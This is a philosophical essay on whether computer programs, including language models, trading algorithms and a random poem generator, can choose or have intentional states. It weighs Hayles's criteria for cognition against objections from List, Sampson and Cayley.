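# Can computational systems be cognitive agents that choose and have intentional states?

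## The question and the terms it depends on

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a computer system can literally decide, choose or believe anything. The question now matters in practice because software does work that used to require human judgement. The philosopher List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, observes that AI systems already make, or take part in, decisions about driving, medical diagnosis, banking, legal cases and military targets. But "make decisions" is itself a disputed phrase. Suppose a bank employee tells an applicant, "The system decided to refuse the loan." That sentence has at least three readings, which require very different things to be true of the system.

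On the weakest reading, the system produced one of two possible outputs, "refuse" rather than "grant", just as a tossed coin can land tails rather than heads. A stronger reading adds that the system selected its output by a rule. The program computed a score from the applicant's income and debts, compared it with a cut-off, and returned "refuse" because the score was too low. On the strongest reading, the system refused for reasons of its own. It believed the applicant was a poor risk, wanted to avoid a loss, and turned the application down because of that belief and desire.

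Somebody usually has reasons for a rule, so it is easy to confuse the two. The bank's managers may have put the cut-off where they did because they believed that people below it often default and wanted to lose less money. Those beliefs and wants would be the managers', and whether the software has any of its own is a separate question.

Distinguishing selection from choice helps to keep the readings of the question apart. A selection is any process that ends in one of several possible outputs, whether or not a mind is involved, so the coin and the cut-off rule both select. A choice is a selection by an agent that could have taken another option and took this one because of its own beliefs and goals. Some authors use "choice" more weakly. *Algorithm, Thought, and the Humanities*, a review in Electronic Book Review, quotes the literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles, who uses the word to mean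 "programmatic decisions among alternative courses of action", with no suggestion of free will. The loan program plausibly makes choices in Hayles's sense, but it makes them in the stricter sense only if it is an agent with beliefs and goals.

### Aboutness

Beliefs and goals are about things, a property philosophers call intentionality. Most things lack it. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example of an iceberg, which is not about anything, though a belief about icebergs is. Modern discussion goes back to Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1874 that every mental phenomenon has a "direction toward an object". When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we desire, we desire something. Brentano also held that nothing physical has this feature, which would count against machines having beliefs, and equally against brains having them. An intentional state is a state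 with content in this sense. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) gives hopes, beliefs and desires as examples.

Aboutness is an odd relation, as Dennett and Haugeland point out. A person can want a two-ton diamond even if there has never been one, but nobody can sit on a chair that does not exist. A belief also cannot change objects the way a sitter can change chairs, because a belief about a house would be a different belief from one about a frog. And it matters how the believer picks the object out. If a loan officer believes that applicant 218 is a poor risk, without knowing that applicant 218 is the officer's own landlord, it does not follow that the officer believes the landlord is a poor risk.

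An intentional state is one that is about something. "Intentionality" sounds like doing something on purpose, but intending is only one intentional state among many. A fear of flying, for example, is about flying but involves no plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the term to the Latin *tendere* and compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Beliefs, hopes, love and hatred all have intentionality, though intentions play a special part in bringing about action. The loan program therefore raises two separate questions, whether anything inside it is about the applicant and whether it intended to turn the applicant down. Even if something inside the program is about the applicant, the program may not have intended the rejection.

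### Intrinsic and derived intentionality

A thermometer that shows 22°C has a reading about the temperature of the room. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that the reading gets this meaning from the people who design and read thermometers. If the number is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake. Keshet contrasts it with a person who looks into a yard and thinks there is a dog there. If the yard is empty, the person is mistaken. The thought has its meaning for the person who thinks it, however an observer interprets it.

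The thermometer's aboutness is derived, meaning that the reading has it only because people use or interpret the instrument in a certain way. The thought has intrinsic intentionality, which is aboutness that a state has in itself, without an outside interpreter. Many authors call this "original" intentionality, though the definitions do not match exactly. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, defines original intentionality as the kind that cannot be explained by something else that already has intentionality. Keshet also requires a subject to whom the state means something, which looks harder for a machine to meet.

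Language is the most thoroughly studied case of derived intentionality. Speaks describes an account on which a sentence means what it does in a community because of what speakers mean by it, and what a speaker means depends on the belief the speaker intends to produce in the audience. The sentence's aboutness therefore derives from the aboutness of speakers' intentions. John Searle, whose Chinese room argument is the best-known case against machine understanding, holds a view of this general kind. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, he grounds the meaning of language in the intrinsic intentionality of the mind or brain.

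The loan program's score has at least derived intentionality, since the bank's staff use it as a measure of creditworthiness. The harder question is whether a computer could have original intentionality, and some philosophers reject the terms of that question. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, divides the field into those who hold that human minds have original intentionality, including Searle, Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, and those who doubt it, including W. V. O. Quine and Dennett himself. Dennett applies the same rules of interpretation to people as to vending machines. On this view, having only derived intentionality is not a defect in a computer, because people have only derived intentionality too.

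### Agents, decisions and choices

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that changes something else, such as an acid that corrodes a metal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* sets this sense aside for a standard conception, on which an agent is a being that can act intentionally. A weaker notion, minimal agency, requires no mental representation, and its proponents apply it to bacteria. In this report, "agent" without a qualifier means a system that acts towards goals on the basis of intentional states.

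List gives a similar definition and also defines the states themselves. A belief is a representation of how things are. A desire is a representation of a state of affairs to bring about, or a ranking of several. Neither definition mentions language, a brain or feelings, so it is at least possible for a program to satisfy them.

Choosing requires more than being an agent. List gives three conditions for free will, which together define choice in the strict sense fairly precisely: the system is an intentional agent, it has more than one course of action open to it, and its intentional states control what it does. By control, List means that the state makes the difference to the action. Suppose a committee member raises an arm to vote yes. The intention to vote yes is what List calls a difference-making cause if the arm would have stayed down without it, and would have gone up with it in other,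 similar circumstances. In the loan example, a goal or belief of the program's own would control the refusal if the program would not have refused without it, and would have refused with it in similar cases. It is disputed whether a program whose output follows strictly from its input ever has a second option open to it.

The "because" in "because of its own beliefs and goals" requires more than that a belief or goal cause the behavior. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The thought of letting go unnerves the climber so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. The climber's own mental state caused the fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally, or even act. A belief or desire has to cause the action in the right way, and philosophers have found it very hard to say what that way is.

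"Decision" has a strong and a weak sense. In the strong sense, to decide is to form an intention, usually in order to settle a question about what to do. The philosopher Alfred Mele analyses decisions along these lines. In the weak sense, common in offices and engineering, a decision is the outcome of a procedure, whoever or whatever carried it out. The bank has a decision on the loan in the weak sense, but the system made a decision in the strong sense only if it can form intentions.

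### Cognition and consciousness

Consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it feels like to be in pain or to see red. Cognition is harder to define. *What is cognition?* (Bayne, Brainard and colleagues, 2019) collects the answers of eleven researchers invited by the journal *Current Biology* to define the word, and their answers conflict. The psychologist Richard Byrne counts every process of acquiring, storing, retrieving and processing information, conscious or not. Lars Chittka, who studies animal behaviour, objects that such wide definitions let people claim cognition for plants when the evidence shows only information processing. He requires some processing beyond a response to current input, such as combining information from separate events into something new.

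The philosopher Tim Bayne ties cognition to concepts and sets two tests for having them. An animal that can represent a lion as wanting to eat it must also be able to represent itself as wanting to eat the lion, and must be able to represent lions when none are around. Bayne does not expect any definition of cognition to cover every legitimate use of the word, and thinks each will involve some stipulation. Facchin, in *Why can't we say what cognition is (at least for the time being)*, goes further and argues that, in the present state of cognitive science, no one can identify conditions that all cognition meets and nothing else does.

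We can ask whether a machine has cognition, holds beliefs or makes choices without first settling whether it has experiences. Byrne's definition explicitly separates these questions. Hayles, interviewed in Right Click Save's *When We Became Posthuman*, credits all living things with some cognitive capacities, including the many that are not conscious. None of List's three conditions mentions consciousness. The questions are harder to separate in Keshet's work, because a state may need a subject with experiences in order to mean something to that subject.

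### What a language model is

Much of the current argument is about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units arranged in layers, and its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections. In pre-training, developers run vast amounts of text, most of it written by people, through the network and automatically adjust these strengths so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. To generate text, the network computes a probability for each possible next token, and software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After pre-training, the network can continue texts of all kinds. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on examples of good answers, and reward outputs that people prefer or that pass a check,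 such as a correct result in mathematics. They have also trained many recent models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, distinguishes the model from the system that developers build around it, which may include content filters, web access, other tools, and software that lets the model plan and act over many steps.

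That distinction affects what verbs like "decide" apply to. If a chatbot looks up the weather, the model and the software that runs the search produce the behaviour together, so "the model decided to check" already assumes a view about which part did what. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends keeping "belief", "desire" and "intention" for carefully specified functional roles, meaning jobs that a state does inside the system, and not using them as casual descriptions.

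The philosopher Grindrod has argued that a language model's words are about the world, because the model produces them by using a mapping between its internal states and outside facts. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that even if Grindrod is right, it does not follow that the model carries out the mapping intentionally or has any mental properties. The reply seems correct as far as it goes, since meaningful output does not establish an intention to mean something.

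### Three questions for any case

Anyone who says that a machine, such as a thermostat or a language model, chose something has three questions to answer. The first is what distinguishes things that have cognition from things that do not. To answer it, they have to name a feature, such as learning or having states that represent the world, and show that the machine has it.

Being on that side may not justify saying that the system chose. Byrne had animals in mind, but the wording of Byrne's definition would also cover the loan program, because the program stores and processes information. Meeting the definition leaves entirely open whether the program refused anyone for reasons of its own.

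The strongest objection to a proposed feature may be that it is too easy to have, so that thermometers qualify, or that it is too demanding, so that it rules out animals and people who plainly make choices.

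## Hayles's line between cognizers and noncognizers

In *Unthought* (2017), N. Katherine Hayles separates thinking, which involves consciousness and high-level reasoning, from cognition, which she defines broadly as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". According to Electronic Book Review, she finds cognition in every living thing and in many technical systems, which she calls cognizers. She classes material processes and inanimate objects as noncognizers.

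Hayles illustrates the difference with a glacier and a tree. A glacier is a noncognizer because it cannot choose between a shady valley and a sunny plain. A tree that moves its leaves to catch more sunlight does choose, in her weak sense of the word, even though it is only carrying out a genetic program.

Hayles had already used the glacier example in *Cognition Everywhere* (2014), where her distinction relies less on choice. There she contrasts the glacier with a termite mound. Anyone who knows the relevant forces can calculate the glacier's path, and the ice does not adapt. Termites that follow simple rules build a complex structure, and Hayles credits the result with an "intention toward" protecting the colony. In a chapter on finance, *The Cognitive Nonconscious and Automated Trading Algorithms*, she lists several tests for cognition: whether a system changes its behaviour when its environment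 changes, whether its parts interact to produce behaviour that nobody could predict from the parts alone, and whether it processes information and acts on the result. She does not mention choice in any of them. She also accepts that some cases will not fall neatly on either side.

### What the line is for

Hayles draws the line mainly to describe people and machines working together in networks she calls cognitive assemblages. In *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages*, Hayles (2018) explains that information, interpretations and meanings pass between human and technical cognizers, which join and leave the network as needed. The cognizers make the decisions that keep the network adaptable, and they direct the material forces on which it runs. In *Unthought Meets The Assemblage Brain*, a published dialogue, Hayles and Sampson (2018) discuss the example of a busy airport, where controllers,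 tower computers, pilots and onboard computers constantly exchange information to land a plane. An account that treated the computers as inert tools would leave out much of how the plane is landed.

In another of her examples, a military drone with a human pilot still does a good deal by itself, such as adjusting its fans to stay level, and the assemblage around it includes commanders, lawyers and presidential staff. A drone that flew whole missions alone would be an extreme version of the same arrangement.

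Hayles makes her boldest claims about high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell faster than any person could. In *Unthought* she writes that these algorithms "draw inferences, analyze contexts, and make decisions in milliseconds". The chapter on finance gives a simpler case from Amazon, where two sellers offered the same book, *The Making of a Fly*. Seller A's program priced the book at 1.27 times seller B's price, and seller B's program priced it at 0.998 times seller A's. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.267, so it would take about fifty rounds to go from the starting price of $199 to $23,698,655.93, which the book reached in ten days.

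The same chapter describes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. A program was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4 billion, and was set to keep its sales near 9 per cent of the market's total volume. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another within milliseconds. This raised the total volume, so the program sold more to stay near 9 per cent. The Dow Jones index fell 700 points in two minutes and then recovered almost as fast.

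No person decided to ask $23 million for a book about flies. The programs did decide in the weak sense of the word, but the lack of a human decision at that moment does not show that a program formed an intention. Each program multiplied a number by a constant, and nothing in Hayles's account suggests that either of them wanted the money.

### The five criteria

"Interprets" and "meaning" are hard to apply to a new case, and Hayles later replaced them with a checklist. Her undated essay *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)* gives five criteria that behaviour must meet to count as cognitive: sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning (SIRAL). The criteria should separate cognition from adaptation, by which she means an inflexible, automatic response that evolution has built in. They should also exclude devices that work only by automatic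 feedback.

Sensing means receiving information from the environment, which even a bacterium does. What an organism can sense determines its *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as it exists for that organism. For example, the *Umwelt* of many insects includes ultraviolet patterns that guide them to flowers and that humans can't see.

Hayles draws on a classic 1959 paper, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, to explain interpreting. It showed that a frog's eye organizes the signal before it reaches the brain, rather than sending a copy of the light that falls on it, so much interpretation happens before any awareness. Hayles says that interpreting "implies selecting from options" and that an interpretation can therefore be wrong. She sees only a chain of causes where there is no selection, and classes this as adaptation.

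Her best example of a flexible response comes from the biologist Karen Warkentin, who noticed in Costa Rica that tree frog embryos hatched when she bumped into their eggs. Biologists had generally thought of hatching as automatic. Warkentin and her colleagues put eggs in cages with cat-eyed snakes, which prey on them, and confirmed that embryos under attack can hatch early. Some burst out of eggs that were already in a snake's mouth.

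To anticipate is to prepare for something that has not happened yet. An orca blows bubbles to make fish bunch together before it eats them. Plants have no neurons, but the Cornish mallow turns its leaves at night towards the place where the sun will rise, and continues to do so for a few days without sunlight. Paco Calvo, who studies plant behaviour, suggests that plants may have an internal model of how the sun will move.

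Learning means changing behaviour as a result of earlier experience. Monica Gagliano's team repeatedly dropped sensitive plants (*Mimosa pudica*), which fold their leaves when disturbed, and the plants stopped folding in response to the harmless drops. Those in dim light, for which folding is most harmful, learned faster, and they still did not fold when dropped after a month undisturbed. Gagliano's team also reported that young pea plants learned to associate a fan with light and then grew in response to the fan alone. This result is less certain because Kasey Markel could not reproduce it, though Gagliano's team replied that Markel had used different lighting.

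Hayles also tests the criteria on a case that should fail them. In 1853 Eduard Pflüger removed the brains of frogs and put filter paper soaked in acid on their bellies. One leg reached for the spot and wiped at the acid. If Pflüger cut off that leg, the other leg made the same movement. Hayles says that the frogs sensed and interpreted the acid, but that their response was not cognitive because it was automatic, with no flexibility, anticipation or learning.

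This verdict is hard to reconcile with the definitions. If interpreting means selecting from options, a frog that interprets the acid has already selected something. Using the other leg when the first is gone also looks like a flexible response. Hayles could say that the switch is built in, but early hatching may also be a built-in reflex, set off by shaking. "Flexible" needs a more precise definition to distinguish the embryos from the brainless frogs. Learning distinguishes the frogs more clearly from a mimosa, because nothing in the experiment suggests that the frogs' wiping changed with experience.

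### Applying the criteria to language models

Hayles argues that language models meet all five criteria, but she has to alter the one about sensing. A model has no access to its physical surroundings, which are server farms, so Hayles says it senses a "conceptual environment" instead, which consists of the representations it has built from its training texts. This is a very loose use of the word, since sensing normally brings in something from outside and these representations are already part of the model. The user's prompt seems a better candidate for what a model senses. But if reading a prompt counts as sensing, so does the loan program's reading of an applicant's income, and the criterion excludes very little.

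Hayles holds that interpretation happens through networks of correlations between words. In Stephen Wolfram's map of GPT-2, an early language model, "cat" relates to "kitten" as "adult" relates to "child". Larger networks of this kind encode a lot about families, colours and social rank, and she thinks models draw inferences from them that no training text states.

As evidence of flexibility, Hayles points out that a model's answers vary with context, and even when a user repeats the same prompt. Only the variation with context supports her case. Sampling, the random draw that picks each token, can produce the other kind. Random variation alone isn't evidence of flexibility, since coin tosses vary too. The tree frog embryos are flexible because they hatch early in response to a snake attack, not merely because their hatching times vary.

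Hayles argues that models can anticipate because they can predict how people will react. If someone leaves a pair of glasses on a table and a friend moves them, a model can work out what the owner will expect. Anticipation is probably the criterion that language models meet most easily, provided that it does not require having something at stake. But Hayles introduces anticipation as crucial to an organism's survival, and a model's survival does not depend on its predictions.

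In October 2024 Hayles asked ChatGPT 3.5 about Henry James's novella *The Figure in the Carpet*, in which a critic hunts for the hidden idea in a novelist's work and never finds it. The model got names wrong, at one point giving the critic the novelist's name. When she asked why another character succeeds where the critic fails, it credited him with "a fresh perspective and an open mind", for which she found little support in the text. But she would have given a student an A for its answer about what the story implies about the human sense of self. She concludes that such answers cannot be mere strings of likely next words, though whether she is right depends on what prediction involves. The good answer is evidence that the model can process a text in complex ways, but it is weaker evidence about choice, since a system could produce an excellent reading of James without wanting to.

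Hayles says that language models have no bodily experience, no long-term memory and no self in the human sense, and that they have a model of language but not of the world. She also says they have no emotions, desires or preferences, so by her own description a language model can be a cognizer and still lack the goals that a choice in the strict sense requires.

Hayles is less sparing in *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages*, where she credits a computer running a simple poetry program with beliefs, desires and intentions. But its desires amount to "fulfilling the functions specified by the program", and by that standard the loan program has desires too.

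### Does training count as learning?

Hayles says that language models "clearly learn from their experiences", because learning enables them to use language. This learning takes place during training. When people use the finished model, the strengths of its connections normally stay fixed, and Hayles notes that it loses its memory of a session when the session ends. Gagliano's mimosas, by contrast, learned during the same life in which they used what they had learned.

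Her treatment of yeast complicates this. Yitzhak Pilpel's team at the Weizmann Institute found that when wine yeast begins to warm, it activates genes for coping with the hotter conditions that come later in fermentation. Hayles still counts this as an adaptation because it works through genetics. If training is like evolution in that it shapes a system before the system is used, then a language model's abilities might be adaptations too.

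The analogy with evolution is not very good, though, because training is closer to an individual's education. Evolution varies many organisms and keeps those that reproduce, whereas training adjusts one network step by step in response to text it has just processed. A system also does not seem to need to keep learning in order to have learned. Hayles mentions Jimmie G., a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who could no longer form new memories. He had still learned what he knew from before.

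So it is reasonable to say that a trained model *has* learned. It is less clear whether it *can* learn, and Hayles's criterion is that the organism "can change its behaviors". Within a session, a model can use a correction the user made earlier, which is a short-lived form of learning. Many chatbots now also save notes and insert them into later sessions, but that memory belongs to the software around the model, so the whole system may meet the criterion rather than the model alone.

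### Can being a cognizer show that a system chooses?

*Unthought* includes choice in its definition of a cognizer. There is nothing wrong with this definition, but it means that classifying a system as a cognizer cannot be independent evidence that the system chooses. For example, nobody could establish that a trading program is a cognizer without first establishing that it chooses. An abstract of Hayles (2016), in *Cognitive Assemblages*, also includes choice, describing the simplest cognitive processes as "using information to make choices within contexts".

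SIRAL does better, at least in part, because a researcher can test for learning by counting how often a plant folds its leaves, without first deciding whether the plant chooses. Much the same is true of sensing and anticipating. The other two criteria still involve choice, because Hayles explains interpreting as selecting from options and says that a flexible response implies options.

Whether SIRAL is circular depends on what counts as an option. If a system has options whenever it can produce different outputs in different conditions, an observer can check for them without assuming that the system chooses. But the criteria then establish only selection, which the loan program also performs. If having options means that the system could have done otherwise for reasons of its own, we would need to know that it chooses before we could say that it interprets. SIRAL therefore avoids circularity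 only on the first, weaker reading, which does not support a claim of choice in the strict sense.

One part of Hayles's account does go beyond selection. She says that an interpretation can be wrong, unlike a coin that lands tails. But being wrong requires a standard, which raises the question of where a machine's standard comes from. In the dialogue with Sampson, she says that meaning for living things rests ultimately on survival, so a tree that drops its leaves during a cold week in August has made an error that is bad for the tree. She says in the same passage that computers have no innate imperative to survive and that people design them for purposes, though she prefers the term "design mandates" because "purpose" would suggest that the computer knows it has one. The two pricing programs on Amazon followed their rules perfectly, and the $23 million price was a mistake only by the standard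 of the sellers, who presumably wanted to sell the book.

Hayles bases a reply on the "if/else" command, which makes a program do one thing if a condition holds and another if it does not. Following the philosopher John Dewey, she locates the meaning of an action in its consequences. She argues that a program carrying out such a command makes meaning, because its decision amounts to an anticipation of what will follow. But in many programs, the programmer did the anticipating. A loan program that refuses everyone with a score below 600 has no expectation about repayment that could turn out to be wrong, and it will keep refusing those applicants even if all of them would have repaid.

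Hayles would also object to demanding that a machine have standards independent of people. In *Can Computers Create Meanings?* (2019), she answers the biological anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who holds that computers are not cognitive and perform only mechanical operations. She uses "biologism" for the assumption that a thing must be autonomous to be cognitive, and argues that computers evolve through their partnership with humans. She may well be right about cognition. But if the purposes belong to the partnership, the natural candidate for the chooser is the partnership or the people in it, and her argument doesn't strengthen the case that the program itself chooses.

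### The tree, the yeast and the pricing program

Hayles's 2017 tree example is hard to reconcile with the later criteria. *Unthought* counts the tree's leaf movements as choice even though genes program them, while the criteria in the SIRAL essay are supposed to exclude automatic biological adaptations. Hayles could still count this tree as a chooser by showing that its movements are flexible, as those of Calvo's sunflowers seem to be, since they adjust over several days when someone turns the plants around. But that would replace her original reason for counting the tree as a chooser.

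Leaf fall is harder to defend as an example of cognition. In the 2019 essay, Hayles describes how falling temperatures cause a deciduous tree to withdraw its sap, so that the leaves grow fragile and drop. She writes that we might say the tree anticipates winter, though it has no conception of winter and the changes happen because they proved reliable in the species' history. The SIRAL essay uses leaf fall again, as a sign of approaching winter. Yet the tree's response looks just like the yeast's, in which an inherited response to an early signal prepares the organism for what usually comes next. If the yeast's response is only an adaptation, the tree's should be too. A tree might still qualify as a cognizer because of other things it does, but then Hayles's line would separate some of the tree's behaviour from the rest.

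Hayles sometimes closes the gap by broadening what counts as learning. She writes in the SIRAL essay that an organism's model of its world contains what it has learned, either as an individual or "through evolutionary time as a species". The tree and the yeast would then meet her criteria. But so would every other adaptation, since natural selection shaped them all, and the criteria would no longer exclude what she designed them to exclude.

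Her position on living things has hardly changed. Larsen (2026), reviewing Hayles's 2025 book *Bacteria to AI*, quotes her as saying that "all biological life forms have cognitive capabilities". In an interview with Right Click Save, she included even viruses, arguing that anything alive must process information to survive. This argument relies on viruses being alive and does not show that any single virus anticipates or learns, as SIRAL requires.

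Her view of machines has changed more. In 2014 she wrote that for nonconscious cognition "meaning has no meaning", but by 2018 she was arguing that computers produce meanings for themselves. She has also moved the line between cognitive and noncognitive machines. *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages* describes a spectrum of computer cognition that starts with simple programs. According to the summary of a more recent interview, unSILOed Podcast's *Bacteria to AI*, she treats deterministic mechanisms as noncognitive, and modern systems and language models as cognitive. The summary does not list which programs count as mechanisms, but a rule that multiplies a price by 1.27 is about as mechanical as software can be. The rule also never learns, so it fails SIRAL regardless. So some programs that Hayles once credited with decisions no longer seem to be cognizers by her own criteria.

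The same summary distinguishes between agents, which are physical processes without choices, and actors, which are cognitive systems that select. "Agent" here means only something that has causal effects, so calling a glacier an agent does not imply that it has goals.

### Sampson's storm

Tony D. Sampson, a theorist of digital media, doubts that the line should be drawn at information processing. In Hayles and Sampson's dialogue, both reject the idea that the brain is a computer that manipulates symbols, but Sampson suspects that Hayles has kept too much of that idea by replacing symbols with signs. He asks where in the brain anyone can observe signs being coded and decoded, and he objects that human decisions are full of feeling, which computers can read and imitate but do not have. He also thinks her line leaves out things that matter. For example, a storm may change direction because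 human technology has altered sea temperatures, and Sampson is willing to call this a "nonintentional decision".

Hayles answers the first point with biosemiotics, the study of signs in living things. A sign requires an interpreter, a "someone" for whom it means something. For example, proteins on a cell's membrane detect foreign bacteria and signal to the cell that an invader is present. This information matters because of what it does for the cell, and Hayles calls it a "difference that makes a difference", a phrase borrowed from Gregory Bateson. This is a reasonable account of why a cell differs from a storm, but it helps less with computers unless they also contain a "someone".

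Hayles insists that computers have intentions. Her example is Dragon Dictate, a program that turns speech into text and improves as the user corrects its errors. She describes its intention as arriving at a text that matches that user's voice and vocabulary. The program learns in use and has a target it can miss, but the developers set that target and the user decides when the program has missed it. The example clearly shows a process that runs towards a goal, while the dispute is about whether the goal is the program's own.

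Hayles argues that rocks and hurricanes do not make choices or interpretations, because scientists can explain their behaviour as the result of all the forces involved, without mentioning choice. But engineers can explain a computer in the same way, by following voltages through its circuits. If an explanation without choice is enough to exclude a hurricane from the cognizers, it should exclude a computer too. Hayles could answer that talk of choices helps predict computers but not storms. That would be a different argument, close to Dennett's, and it would need evidence about prediction.

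Predictability does not obviously help her either. In The Good Robot's *Symbiosis From Bacteria to AI with N. Katherine Hayles* (2025), she says that ordinary software is "overwhelmingly predictable" and that neural networks are the exception, because their parameters change with the data. Weather is also hard to predict, but Hayles anticipates this objection. She says that a chaotic system such as the weather is unpredictable because nobody knows its starting conditions exactly, whereas organisms are unpredictable because of their "intentions and selections". This makes the argument circular again, because we would already have to know that a neural network has intentions to know that it is unpredictable in the way an organism is, rather than in the way the weather is.

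Hayles does not claim that her approach is better than Sampson's for every purpose. She tells him that their goals differ and that she wants a framework that covers people, other organisms and computers in common terms. She says his emphasis on feeling would not serve that goal because computers have no emotions. This is a good reason to use a wide definition of cognition when describing an airport, where controllers and computers depend on each other's outputs. It does not settle whether the computer in the control tower ever has a reason of its own for what it does.

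## A poem generator: does a program that picks words choose them?

Nick Montfort's poem generator *Taroko Gorge* fits on one page, so it can be read in full for signs of a reason, while the software in a control tower is far too large for that. Montfort, a poet and programmer, wrote most of it in January 2009 at Taiwan's Taroko Gorge national park. Hayles treats the computer that runs it as a co-author, which makes the program a good test of whether picking a word can amount to choosing it.

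Mark Marino reprints the whole program in *Generative Code*, a chapter on code as poetry. Every stanza opens with a "path" line, which has a subject, a verb and an object, such as "Monkeys frame the stones." Up to two "site" lines may follow, each with only a noun and a verb ("Forests dwell."). Another path line comes next, and the stanza ends with a "cave" line, a command that breaks off after its adjectives, such as "enter the sinuous". Each slot in a line has its own list of words. The first noun in a path line, for example, comes from a list of eight things a walker might see above the path: brow, mist, shape, layer, the crag, stone, forest and height. The program fills each slot at random, prints the line, waits 1.2 seconds and carries on until someone stops it. Montfort's lists allow 2,176 different path lines, few enough to write out by hand.

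### Same seed, same poem

Programs like this one normally get their random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a formula that turns each number into the next so that the results look patternless. The starting number is called the seed.

Suppose a toy version of the program uses the pattern "The ___ sweeps the ___. The ___ hums." and the word list *mist, forest, stone, crag*. To get each new number, it multiplies the last one by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16, which is always between 0 and 15. Numbers from 0 to 3 give "mist", 4 to 7 "forest", 8 to 11 "stone", and 12 to 15 "crag".

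With a seed of 7, the first step gives 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 6, so the first word is "forest". The next two numbers are 1 and 8, and the poem reads "The forest sweeps the mist. The stone hums." A seed of 11 gives 10, 5 and 12, which produce "The stone sweeps the forest. The crag hums." Starting from 7 always produces the first poem. There are 64 ways to fill the three slots, but the program can produce at most 16 of them because it has only 16 seeds.

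Montfort wrote *Taroko Gorge* in Python, whose random number generator is much better than this one but works on the same principle. The program doesn't set a seed, so Python supplies a new one each time the program starts, and the poems differ. If Montfort had fixed the seed, every run would give the same poem.

Suppose someone replaces "forest" in the toy list with "zombie". Seed 7 then gives "The zombie sweeps the mist." The formula produces a 6 both times, and for a 6 the program picks the second word in the list, whatever it is, so nothing about forests helped to select "forest". A truly random source, such as radioactive decay, would make the poem unrepeatable, but the program would still pick a position in the list without regard to the word there.

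### Hayles's co-author

Hayles accepts that the program "understands nothing about the semantic content" of its vocabulary. But she thinks it does know its data structures, which kind of word goes in which slot, the randomizer, the display colours and the scrolling speed. In her view this is much more detailed than the rule book in Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who understands no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following instructions. She also points out that Montfort does not control which lines appear. She compares the result to the work of the composer John Cage, who set the parameters of his pieces by chance and then carried them out exactly. She calls generative poetry a collaboration between the programmer's choices and the computer's random selections.

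Montfort doesn't control which line comes next, but it doesn't follow that the program does. If a couple throw dice to decide where to eat, neither the couple nor the dice control the result.

Hayles's argument also relies heavily on the word "knows." One belief she attributes to the computer is that the screen will respond to its commands. If someone unplugged the monitor, *Taroko Gorge* would go on producing a line every 1.2 seconds. The program has instructions for printing but doesn't track whether the printing worked, so no evidence could change this supposed belief, and a state that no evidence could change isn't really a belief.

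### Cayley's reply

John Cayley (2026), a poet who writes programs of this kind himself, answers Hayles's essay directly in *Literary Texts as Cognitive Codependents*. He begins by arguing that Montfort designed everything the program supposedly knows, except for the randomizer, which other people built into the programming language. The program itself makes only a small number of pseudo-random picks, and Cayley finds it hard to see how those give it a share of the creativity.

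Scott Rettberg's *Tokyo Garage* supports this. Rettberg kept Montfort's code, replaced the words, and got lines like "Mystics perspire." The new subject, a city Rettberg had never visited, came entirely from the words Rettberg supplied.

Still, whether a program chooses words depends on how it selects them, not on where the options came from. A diner who orders from a menu makes a choice, even though the restaurant wrote every item on it. Cayley has a better argument about the selection itself. Cognition in Hayles's sense requires interpretation, and he objects that a random draw doesn't interpret anything. The diner picks the soup because of what soup is like, whereas the toy program picks "forest" because 6 falls between 4 and 7. This objection seems decisive for *Taroko Gorge*. The program has no belief or goal that affects which word it selects, so it does not choose words in the strict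 sense.

Cayley also holds that words inside a computer are purely formal. They are patterns of 1s and 0s that a program can compare and rearrange, and they only look like language when a screen displays them and somebody reads them. Montfort's poem illustrates this. Forests sometimes turn into monkeys in the poem, and the Python code in *Generative Code* finds the forests by checking whether the noun begins with an "f". If a remixer added "fog" to the list, fog would sometimes turn into monkeys too. A JavaScript version posted online, *Taroko Gorge Gist* (markcmarino, 2012), would avoid this mistake because it checks for the whole word "forest", but it still only compares letters.

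If the program does not supply the meaning, the reader must supply it. Cayley borrows the French writer Maurice Blanchot's idea that a text becomes a literary work only when someone reads it. Cayley's own example is a short program, *The code is saying*, that breaks its own code into words and outputs 256 of them at random. Many of the words come from his reading of the philosopher Henri Bergson, and he finds that the output prompts new thoughts about Bergson. One variable is called "whatIAmGenerating", a name that means something to Cayley but that the program uses only as text to cut up.

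Blanchot's idea also applies to printed books, so it cannot by itself distinguish a program from a poet. Cayley adds that a book records what an author said, and that readers try to find roughly the meaning the author intended. Nobody meant anything by the specific line "Mystics perspire", although Rettberg intended the lists to allow lines like it.

Cayley therefore wants to replace Hayles's "assemblage" with "codependency". In programming, a dependency is a piece of software that another piece needs to run. He thinks such pieces really are assembled because they share representations and exchange information, whereas a writer and a program do neither. The writer imagines a meaning, relies on the program to help produce it, and adapts to what the program can do. Cayley deliberately keeps some of the unhealthy associations that "codependency" has in popular psychology. He uses a more cheerful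 term, "co-contingency", for cases where a person makes something of output that nobody expected.

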